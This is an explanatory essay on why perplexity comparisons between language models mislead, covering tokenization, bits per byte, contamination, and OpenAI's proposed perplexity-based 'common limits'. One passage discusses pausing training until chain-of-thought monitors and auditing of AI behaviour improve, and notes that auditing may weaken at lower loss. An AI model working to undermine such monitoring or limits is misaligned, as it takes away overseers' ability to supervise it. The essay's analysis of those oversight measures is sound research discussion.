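# Why perplexity comparisons across language models mislead about usefulness and safety

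## What perplexity is and the argument for comparing models by it

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A lower perplexity means the model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. The measure dates from research on speech recognition in the 1970s, and for a long time engineers mainly used it to check whether a change to a model had helped. People now also use it to rank different models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a basis for limits that all the leading AI developers would share.

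We need more than a text-prediction score to conclude that one model is more useful than another, or safer, and the argument required has more steps than people usually spell out.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokenizer splits the text into these units using a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

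Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text. Post-training is everything after that: instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning towards the responses that people (or a model used in their place) prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks, which strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. The figures OpenAI published in November describe base models only.

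To score a model on a text of $N$ tokens, take the probability it gave to each token that actually occurred, take the negative logarithm, and average. The result is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here is the sum for the sentence "The kettle is hot", with one token per word and invented probabilities for two models.

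| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: $-\ln p$ | Model B: probability | Model B: $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.215 | 0.004 | 5.521 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| hot | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| **Total** | | 12.206 | | 10.127 |
| **Loss** (total ÷ 4) | | 3.05 | | 2.53 |
| **Perplexity** | | 21.1 | | 12.6 |

A perplexity of 21 means that model A did as well, on average, as guessing uniformly among 21 tokens at every step. Model B did as well as guessing uniformly among between 12 and 13. Half of model A's total loss comes from the single word "kettle". This is typical, because rare words account for much of the loss. If a model gave the correct token a probability of exactly zero, the loss would be infinite.

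The natural logarithm gives the loss in units called nats. Some writers use base two, which gives bits. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, for example, defines perplexity as two to the power of the cross-entropy. The perplexity is the same either way.

### A predictor is a compressor

Pachocki describes pretraining as the training of "a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". An example shows how a predictor can compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have model B, and the sender wants to transmit "The kettle is hot" in as few bits as possible. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. The slice for "The" has width 0.1. The sender then runs the model again and divides that slice in proportion to the new probabilities, which gives "kettle" a slice of width 0.0004.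 Repeating this for "is" narrows the width to 0.0002, and for "hot" to 0.00004.

That last width is the probability of the whole sentence. To point to an interval of width $w$, the sender needs a binary fraction of about $-\log_2 w$ digits, and at most two more. The receiver makes the same cuts with the same model to recover the tokens. The sentence therefore takes about 14.6 bits with model B and 17.6 with model A, and the few extra digits are negligible for a long text. These are the totals from the table, converted from nats to bits.

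It works in the other direction too. Short codes are in limited supply, because no code may be the beginning of another if the receiver is to know where each one ends. A compressor that spends $\ell(x)$ bits on a text $x$ thus behaves like a predictor that gives it probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$, and over all texts those probabilities add up to at most one. (The count leaves out the model itself, which the receiver has to hold already.)

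The argument for connecting compression with intelligence is that easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar, improve a model's predictions only up to a point. To put high probability on the next line of a computer program, it helps to have tracked what the program does. Pachocki goes further and holds that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training the compressor.

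### Log loss is a proper score

A scoring rule is proper if the true probabilities get the best expected score. Many natural rules are not proper. Suppose that after "The kettle is" the next word is "hot" 70% of the time and "cold" 30% of the time, and we score a model by the plain probability it gave to the word that came. A model that gives "hot" probability $p$ scores $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$ on average. This is highest at $p = 1$, so a model gets the best expected score by giving "cold" a probability of 0 instead of the true 0.3.

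Under log loss the same exaggeration costs something. The true forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A forecast of 0.9 has 0.765, and an even split has 0.693. The general reason is that the expected loss splits into two parts. Write $q$ for the true distribution of the next token and $p$ for the model's:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

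The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting $q$ with $p$. It is never negative. Since $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, the sum $\sum q \ln(p/q)$, which is the negative of the divergence, is at most $\sum p - \sum q$, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $q$.

When two models face the same tokens, the entropy cancels from the difference between their expected losses, leaving only how much closer one model comes to the true probabilities. This is a real advantage, and much of the reason people trust perplexity. But $q$ is the distribution of the test text, so the result doesn't show which model better predicts other text, or whose predictions are more useful for a given purpose.

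### What perplexity has over benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark needs questions, correct answers and some way to tell whether a reply matches them. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) drew on three years of maintaining a popular testing program. They call the difficulty of matching replies to answers the Key Problem, because the same idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings agree are the models under test. Testers work around this with multiple choice, a model as grader, or paid experts, but each has its own problems. On a set of multiple-choice school science questions, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50% when the questions were laid out in one common style and 72% in another. With the same change, Falcon-7B, a model of about the same size, fell from 40%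 to 26%.

Perplexity doesn't require a separate answer key, because the text supplies the correct token at every position. A file of a million tokens therefore tests a model on a million predictions, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, can also improve when benchmark scores do not. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, it will still almost always fail the question, but its loss on that answer will drop by 6.9 nats. Partly for this reason, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, roughly $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is the compute and the other letters are constants that developers fit to small training runs. OpenAI used this method to forecast GPT-4's final loss. It also forecast the model's pass rate on a subset of a set of Python exercises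 by extrapolating from models with up to 1,000 times less compute, although results on a single exercise sometimes got worse as models grew. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to loss as the basis for a limit but calls it an excellent research tool for such forecasts.

Benchmarks also saturate: scores stop at 100%, and the leading models cluster near the top long before they stop improving. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, summarises Pachocki's view that tests of specific tasks go out of date quickly for this reason, while perplexity has been the same yardstick for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. Loss has a floor, the entropy of the text, but no one has reported a model reaching it.

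Two of these advantages are smaller than they look. Perplexity results also depend on the details of how the test is run. A model can read only so much text at once, so testers often cut a long document into separate windows. The first tokens of each window have almost nothing before them and get poor predictions. A model with a longer window has fewer such tokens, and Biderman and colleagues note that this method skews results in its favour. They also point out that many commercial services hide the probabilities their models assign. Without those probabilities, an outsider cannot compute perplexity and has to trust the developer's number.

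### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

OpenAI's numbers are of that kind, though Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, describes the data as the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and held out of training. The table gives the values that Cornelißen reports, with the abilities that Pachocki's post links to each. The perplexities and probabilities are calculated from the losses, assuming the losses are in nats. Each probability is a geometric mean over tokens.

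| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token | Abilities linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation; the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.8 | under 2.23 | 45% or more | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
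| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Unknown |

Progress from the first ChatGPT to models that produce new mathematics corresponds to a drop in loss of less than a quarter of a nat. This could mean that a small drop in loss can bring large gains in ability, or that readers can learn little from the size of the drop unless they already know which abilities came with it.

The decline has also been very uneven. Cotra and colleagues fit two straight lines to the series and find a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If the later rate held, the successor to a base model at 0.76 would reach the middle of the expected window in about five months. Raschka (2026) takes the chart as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As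 Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the series was flat before the drop, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scoring about the same despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anyone who had watched only this number would have missed that progress. He also notes that the held-out set is small and that the series may not correct for a change of tokenizer.

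In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and then the next limit would apply. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects further transformative abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and allows that current tests may not cover them. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to get worse in that window.

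The mathematics results explain the urgency. According to Cornelißen, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single internal chat thread soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, and Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to AI research itself as early as 2027. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the post does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the post at once. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how smart AI systems get, with safeguards in place before each step up.

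Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list and Cornelißen explains:

- Laboratories measure on their own data, so OpenAI's values do not sit on one scale with Anthropic's or Google's.
- The number does not tell anyone what a model can do. It helps only those who already accept that lower values bring new abilities.
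- It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises ability drastically and does not lower perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low the value can go.

The last of these matters more than it may seem to. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 nats per token removes 44% of the remaining avoidable loss if the entropy of OpenAI's code is 0.60 nats per token, but 12.5% if the entropy is 0.20, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

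Larsen and colleagues think a simple version of the limit would be good but "less good than other pacing proposals", and would keep it as one component among several. Mowshowitz is content, at first, with numbers that can't be compared across companies, because he most wants to see each company's own trend. Tracking that trend is a much more modest use of perplexity than ranking one company's model against another's.

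### Six premises

The ambitious use of perplexity is to conclude that model B is more useful, safer or more dangerous than model A because B has a lower perplexity. That inference requires the following.

1. **The scores share one scale.** Both numbers must average over the same units, or someone must have converted them to a common unit such as bits per byte.
2. **No model has seen the test text.** If model B met the text or a near copy of it in training, its low loss may reflect memory.
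3. **The test text stands for the text that matters.** OpenAI's code may or may not be a good guide to prediction in medicine, law or Swahili.
4. **Better prediction means better task performance.** Loss averages over every token, and success at a task may hang on a few of them.
5. **The ranking survives post-training.** People use models after post-training, and most published perplexities describe them before it.
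6. **The score bears on safety.** Here even the direction is in dispute. One could hope that a model which predicts people better will also understand better what they want from it. The case for common limits runs the opposite way and treats a low perplexity as a mark of abilities that nobody yet knows how to supervise.

Judging usefulness by perplexity requires the first five premises. Judging safety also requires the sixth, and usually relies on the others. A limit on base models doesn't require all of these premises, because it doesn't involve judging which of two products is better. But applying one number to several companies still requires a common scale. The limit also depends on a version of the fifth premise, because it fails if post-training can make a model that stays within the limit outperform one that breaks it.

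In its post, OpenAI makes concessions that bear on the first, fourth and fifth premises, and it uses held-out internal code to try to support the second. The following sections test all six premises in order, starting with the tokenizer.

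## How the tokenizer changes the number

Perplexity is an average per token, and each developer decides what counts as a token. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each plain English letter and two to four for most other characters. BPE starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. A model with a bigger vocabulary will usually read the same passage as fewer, longer tokens.

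Longer tokens are harder to guess, because each one contains more text. So two perplexities share one scale only if the models share a tokenizer. Consider three models reading the same English passage of 1,000 bytes and 160 words:

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| Tokens | 250 | 200 | 300 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
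| **Perplexity** | 7.39 | 12.18 | 6.25 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Word-level perplexity | 22.8 | 22.8 | 31.1 |

Models P and Q both give the passage a probability of $e^{-500}$, so they predict it equally well. Q's perplexity is still 65% higher because the same total log loss is divided among fewer tokens. Model R has the best perplexity of the three even though it predicts the passage worst, giving it a probability about $5\times10^{21}$ times smaller than P and Q do.

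### Bits per byte

The last two rows of the table put the models in the right order because they divide the total loss by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte (BPB) is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. For a text of $B$ bytes that a tokenizer cuts into $N$ tokens, with a loss of $L$ nats per token,

$$\text{BPB} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{N}{B}}_{\text{tokens per byte}} \times \underbrace{\frac{L}{\ln 2}}_{\text{bits per token}}$$

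For model P, 0.25 tokens per byte × 2.885 bits per token is 0.721 bits per byte, and for model Q, 0.20 × 3.607 is also 0.721. To convert a published perplexity to bits per byte, a reader needs to know how many tokens and bytes the test text contained, and if the text is private, only the developer can count them.

Word-level perplexity is the exponential of the total loss divided by the number of words. It also gives P and Q the same score, but it depends on what counts as a word. English speakers can disagree about whether "don't" is one word or two, Chinese has no spaces between words, and a line of code may be mostly brackets. Byte counts are much less ambiguous. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* lists two measures closely related to BPB, bits per character and a per-byte perplexity that the open-source project llama.cpp has explored. Both rescale the same total loss, so they rank models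 exactly as BPB does on any one text.

### Models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that BPB depends on the tokenizer, although researchers often call it "tokenizer-agnostic". They quote eight publications that recommend BPB on those grounds. They test the claim with untrained models. A freshly initialised network of a modern design gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. If BPB removed the tokenizer's influence, all such models should get the same score, since none has been trained.

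They don't tie on loss per token. A uniform guess among $V$ tokens costs $\ln V$ nats, so the smallest vocabulary wins. They don't tie on BPB either:

$$\text{BPB of an untrained model} \;=\; \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V$$

If the vocabulary holds only the 256 single bytes, each byte is one token and takes 8 bits to encode, so the score is 8. As the vocabulary grows, the text needs fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits. The first merges capture very common sequences and greatly reduce the number of tokens. Later merges capture rarer sequences and reduce it only slightly, while each doubling of the vocabulary still adds one bit to every token. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

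The tokenizer makes a large difference even before training. The correct answers in MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam often used to test language models, average 44.3 bytes. An untrained model with a 39,000-token vocabulary needs about 135 bits for such an answer, or roughly 3 bits per byte, while an untrained model that reads single bytes needs 8 bits per byte. This improvement comes entirely from the tokenizer. Its designers built the vocabulary from real text, so common sequences have their own tokens, and a uniform guess among tokens gives ordinary text more probability than a uniform guess among bytes.

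The best vocabulary size for an untrained model also depends heavily on the language. Schaeffer and Koyejo repeated the test with BPE tokenizers built for other corpora and found the minimum at 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, they found no minimum up to about a million tokens.

Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary size can also produce different scores. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE that can merge across word boundaries, so that a frequent phrase becomes one token. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared a BPE tokenizer and a SuperBPE tokenizer, both released by the SuperBPE team with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens. Before any training, their scores on English web text differed by 0.88 bits per byte (BPB). A uniform guess over 200,000 tokens has a loss of 17.6 bits per token, so the whole gap corresponds to a difference of about 50 tokens per 1,000 bytes of text.

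The gap of 0.88 is bigger than the entire score of models P and Q, but it isn't the likely error in a comparison of trained models. Neither tokenizer loses any information, so a sufficiently good model could reach the same minimum score, the entropy of the text, with either one. Training moves both models towards that minimum. The test on untrained models shows that the head start exists, but it doesn't measure how much remains after training, which depends on the size of the network and the amount of data.

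### The unigram-normalized loss

Another proposed remedy adjusts each prediction for how common the token is. Roh and colleagues suggested it in 2020, and Tao and colleagues turned it into a loss in 2024 to work out how large a model's vocabulary should be. Let $u(x)$ be the overall frequency of token $x$. The unigram-normalized loss is

$$L_u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{u(x_i)}$$

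A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to a token with a frequency of 0.001 scores $-\ln 100$, or about −4.6, on that token, where lower is better. A unigram model, which predicts each token from its frequency alone, would score zero. The reasoning is that a large vocabulary contains rarer tokens, which are harder to predict, so a model should get more credit for predicting them.

The trouble is that the number of tokens comes back in. With losses in bits, Schaeffer and Koyejo rearrange the definition into

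$$L_u = \frac{B}{N}\times\big[\text{BPB of the model} - \text{BPB of the unigram model}\big]$$

and a change of tokenizer alters every term on the right. Models P and Q show the effect. Suppose a unigram model needs 7 nats per token with P's tokenizer and 8 with Q's, which has rarer tokens. Then P scores 2.0 − 7 = −5.0 and Q scores 2.5 − 8 = −5.5. Q now looks like the better model, though the two give the passage the same probability.

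Tao and colleagues defended the measure by noting its 0.989 correlation with bits per character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and labelled each with the size of its model. The models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), not counting those that store the vocabulary. Larger models do better on both measures, so a pooled correlation will be high even if the measures are otherwise unrelated. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability in a school with pupils aged five to sixteen because both increase with age.

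The measure is meant to help choose between vocabularies for a model of a given size. Within single sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both measures and pooled the differences, the correlation was 0.057. Errors in reading the chart can't explain this, since shifting every point by up to a pixel kept the correlation between 0.046 and 0.067.

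On the unigram-normalized loss, the best vocabulary had between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on model size. On bits per character, the best was always the largest that Tao and colleagues tried, 96,256 tokens. A developer would therefore build a different model depending on which "tokenizer-independent" score it relied on.

### The tokenizer trilemma

Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no cleverer formula will escape the problem. They treat a tokenizer and a model as a pair. Each pair gives a probability to every possible text, and these probabilities are its predictions. A good score for pairs would seem to need the following properties:

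- Propriety: with the tokenizer fixed, any predictions other than the true probabilities get a worse expected score.
- Consistency: two pairs that make the same predictions get the same score, however they cut up the text.
- Neutrality: untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

The theorem concerns lossless tokenizers, from whose output a program can recover the original text exactly. If the untrained models for two such tokenizers make different predictions, no score has all of these properties.

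The proof is short. Call the untrained pairs $U_1$ and $U_2$, and imagine a world in which all text really does come from $U_1$'s predictions. Because the tokenizer in $U_1$ is lossless, some model that uses it can reproduce $U_2$'s predictions on every text. This copy might have to be enormous, but it exists. In the imagined world $U_1$ is the truth, so by propriety it gets a strictly better expected score than the copy. By consistency, the copy gets the same score as $U_2$. Hence $U_1$ beats $U_2$, and neutrality fails. (The full version also holds the length of the text fixed.)

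The condition that the predictions differ is essential. Suppose a tokenizer cuts text into blocks of $k$ bytes and has a token for every possible block. It then has $256^k$ tokens and uses $1/k$ of a token per byte. An untrained model that gives every token equal probability needs $8k$ bits per token, so it scores exactly 8 BPB for any $k$ that divides the length of the text. These vocabularies are not built from data, so none of them gives the model a head start.

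BPB has propriety and consistency but lacks neutrality. Subtracting the score each model had before training would restore neutrality by measuring how much training changed the score, but two models with identical predictions would then get different results if their scores before training differed. The unigram-normalized loss has the same defect, with the unigram model as the baseline.

### Bits per byte as a test of compressors

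The theorem is a weaker objection to BPB than the word "trilemma" suggests. Nobody uses a model without its tokenizer. If some of a system's information about English is in its vocabulary rather than its network, that information still shortens the files the system compresses. A neutral score has to ignore this information, which is a reason to give up neutrality when comparing complete systems as compressors.

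Schaeffer and Koyejo write that bits per byte (BPB) is a good measure of how many bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a text. They object to using it to decide which of two networks or training methods is better, because the tokenizer remains a confounder. They also object to using it to decide which system is more useful. Across models with different tokenizers, they found that BPB correlated only weakly with task scores.

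So premise 1 can hold if the people comparing the models convert to bits per byte (BPB), use the same text, and claim only that one complete system predicted that text better than another. Even then, there are some caveats about how the probability of a text is defined.

A model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, and many sequences can usually spell the same string. A tokenizer might turn "kettle" into one token, but the model could also produce "ket" followed by "tle", or six single letters. The string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. The standard calculation counts only the sequence the tokenizer produces, so it can overstate the loss but never understate it. If a model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.0040 as one token and a total of 0.0001 across all other sequences, the standard loss is 5.521 nats and the true loss is 5.497.

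Testers generally leave the correction out because the number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. The correction should be small for ordinary text, since nearly all the model's training text was split in the standard way and the model learned to put most of its probability on that split. If the alternatives took 1% of the probability at each of model Q's 200 tokens, the correction would lower the total loss from 500 nats to about 498. The error can be larger for misspellings and unusual names. A model that reads single bytes has only one way to split any text and needs no correction, so the standard method slightly favours it.

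### Comparing across languages

BPB scores are comparable only on the same text, so a score in one language can't be compared directly with a score in another. Much of the difference comes from how many bytes each language needs, not from the model. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer letter takes three. Suppose a model's total loss is 500 nats on an English passage and also on its translation. If the English version is 1,000 bytes long and the translation 2,500, the scores are 0.721 and 0.289 BPB, and the model appears to be far better at the other language. Researchers call the extra length a byte premium.

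*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured how much this matters, using 50 small models from a parallel project. Each was trained on one of ten languages, with one of five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The training text had the same content in every language, about 20 million words' worth. The researchers scored all the models on translations of the same sentences and checked whether the rankings followed features of the writing system or the tokenizer.

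Scores largely tracked the length of the text, whether counted in bytes, characters or tokens. The rank correlation between bits per byte (BPB) and the number of bytes in each language's version of the text was −0.94, so languages with longer encodings tended to score better. Bits per character correlated at −0.81 with the number of characters. Both measures put Chinese last because it expresses the same content in fewer characters and bytes. Perplexity correlated at −0.93 with the number of tokens, and the models with the smallest vocabularies had the best perplexity regardless of language.

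A model can get a respectable perplexity on a language it barely knows. When a tokenizer's vocabulary doesn't cover a script, it splits the text into single bytes. Each letter in the main Khmer block of characters takes three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. A model that has learned only this about Khmer will predict two of every three bytes quite well, and these easy tokens will lower its average perplexity.

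*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total loss on a sentence with the total loss on its translation, without dividing either, so that the unit is a piece of meaning. This total showed no significant correlation with bytes (0.14), tokens (−0.19) or characters (−0.38). With only ten languages, the correlation of −0.38 could easily be chance, but it could also be a real bias that the study was too small to confirm. It is still much weaker than the correlation of −0.94.

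The method requires translations, which exist for some news and encyclopedia text but very little else. The choice of translation can also change the total, although the study found that its sentence scores varied less than the other measures when it swapped translations. *Apples to Apples?* considers BPB suitable for comparing models with different tokenizers on a single test text in a single language, which agrees with the defence of BPB as a test of complete systems.

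### Settings that also move the score

Two people can measure the same model's perplexity on the same file and get different results. Some of the causes have nothing to do with tokenizers, but any comparison of published scores mixes them with tokenizer effects.

Context length matters most, because models predict poorly at the start of each window of text. Suppose the loss is one nat higher on each of the first 100 tokens of a window. This adds 0.098 nats per token to the average loss with windows of 1,024 tokens, and 0.012 with windows of 8,192. The difference, about 0.086, is slightly larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in OpenAI's series. A tokenizer with longer tokens also fits more text into the same number of tokens, so even giving every model 1,024 tokens of context isn't neutral.

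Overlapping windows reduce the problem. A tester can move a 1,024-token window forward by a stride of 512 tokens at a time and, after the first window, score only the second half of each. Every token scored in these later windows then has at least 512 tokens before it. A shorter stride gives a better score but takes more computation, because the model reads the same tokens more times.

The score also depends on how the test handles the beginning of the text. Developers often train a model with a special marker at the start of each document, so leaving the marker out tests the model under conditions that were rare in training. Without a marker, many programs also skip the first token, because the model has no context for predicting it. That token may be a letter or a long word, depending on the tokenizer. If the program drops the token's loss but still counts its bytes, BPB comes out a little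 too low. The error is negligible for a book but noticeable in a test made of thousands of short snippets.

A document's layout can also change BPB, even when the model is the same. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte program is 500 nats, its BPB is 0.721. Suppose replacing the program's tabs with spaces adds 150 bytes. The model can predict the extra spaces almost perfectly, so the total loss barely changes and BPB falls to 0.627. Two models tested on the same file benefit about equally, but the benefit differs when two companies each test on their own code, with their own indentation habits.

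### OpenAI's change of tokenizer

OpenAI's chart of its base models may contain this kind of error. The company used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o, which increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the switch. Raschka explains the plotted values as an average over tokens. If that average is uncorrected, the points before and after the switch are in different units, even though the test set stayed the same.

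An uncorrected chart would probably understate progress. Suppose, for illustration, that o200k splits OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4, which had a loss of 0.91 nats per token, would score 0.96 with o200k. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so it would be about 5% better in bits per byte, and the flat stretch from 2023 to late 2025 would be partly an artefact of the tokenizer. But a bigger vocabulary doesn't guarantee fewer tokens on every kind of text. If o200k needed more tokens for this code, the chart would overstate progress.

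The correction would also reduce the acceleration that Cotra and colleagues describe. In their fit to the published values, the decline since February 2026 is seven times as fast as the earlier one. On the same assumption as before, and by a rough calculation, the corrected decline would be about four times as fast. Explaining the acceleration away entirely would take a much larger difference between the tokenizers, or another change of tokenizer in 2026. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible.

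OpenAI does not appear to have answered the question as of early December 2026. Because the test set is fixed, OpenAI would only need to count its bytes once and its tokens once with each tokenizer to convert all 13 values to bits per byte.

Outsiders have already done something similar for models with downloadable weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, scored the base models behind 19 such systems from several developers and normalized the results to remove the tokenizers' effect. Schaeffer and Koyejo argue that no normalization can remove it completely, but Ivanov's at least puts the models on a common scale as predictors of the same text.

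The choice of unit matters more when perplexity is used to set a limit. Pachocki wants perplexity as "a metric to compare between model developers". If the limit were 0.70 nats per token, a company with a model at 0.68 could train its successor with a coarser tokenizer that produced 10% fewer tokens. If the new model predicted the code exactly as well, it would score about 0.76, level with a model OpenAI already has. A limit in bits per byte would close this particular loophole.

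Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's. Differences in nats per token can't be compared directly between the two charts, but percentage changes are more reliable. If a company keeps the same tokenizer and test text, a 10% fall in loss per token is also a 10% fall in bits per byte.

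## Test text the model has already seen

Bits per byte puts two models' scores on one scale, but a low score can still come from memorization. Developers train models on a large part of the public web, which also contains most published test text. Contamination is the presence of test text, or near copies of it, in a model's training data. A model's loss on a passage it has memorized is a poor measure of how well it predicts other text.

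### Copies, near copies and discussion

An exact copy of the test text in the training data gives the model every token in order. A near copy might be a later edition of an encyclopedia article, a program with its variables renamed, or a reworded maths problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) raises the same concern about fragments of solutions, records of people discussing the questions, and synthetic data.

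Looser kinds of contamination, such as rewording or discussion of the test text, should affect perplexity less than task scores. A reworded maths problem can teach a model the solution, but it doesn't reveal the exact wording of the original. Discussion helps even less, mostly with names, numbers and answers. It is doubtful that discussion should count as contamination in a perplexity test, since picking up facts is part of what pretraining is for. A model that has read about an earthquake ought to predict a news report about it better.

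### How memorization lowers loss

Much of what a model learns from a passage in pretraining helps it predict similar text, but some of it applies only to that passage. If the passage appears often enough in the training data, a model given its opening words will put nearly all its probability on the words that follow. Larger models have more parameters to store such associations.

Suppose a model has a loss of $L$ on text it hasn't memorized and $m$ on text it has. If a share $f$ of the test tokens lies in memorized passages, the measured loss is

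$$L_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,L + f\,m$$

If a model's loss is 2.0 nats per token on new text and 0.1 on memorized text, and 5% of the test tokens are memorized, its average loss falls to 1.905. Its perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.72, although it predicts new text no better than before. A second model with a loss of 1.95 and nothing memorized would predict new text better but have a higher test perplexity, 7.03.

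### Measured effects on loss

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train the same model with and without the test text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) does this. It reports that the Pile, a public training corpus, contains the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 test and development sentences in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The experiment added 82 books missing from the Pile to the training data of some models but not others. In one pair, word-level perplexity on the leaked sentences was 126.34 without the books and 123.84 with them, a difference of 0.02 nats per word. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on each book twice, its perplexity fell by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by 0.8 on the other test sentences. Adding 82 different LibriSpeech books lowered perplexity on the leaked sentences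 by only 0.6, so most of the gain came from training on the sentences themselves rather than on more old novels.

Heavier contamination has much larger effects. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve of test-set loss against computing power. The predicted loss with unlimited computing power was 3.594 nats per token with no copies and 0.035 with 316. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a test-set loss below the 3.594 predicted for clean training with unlimited computing power.

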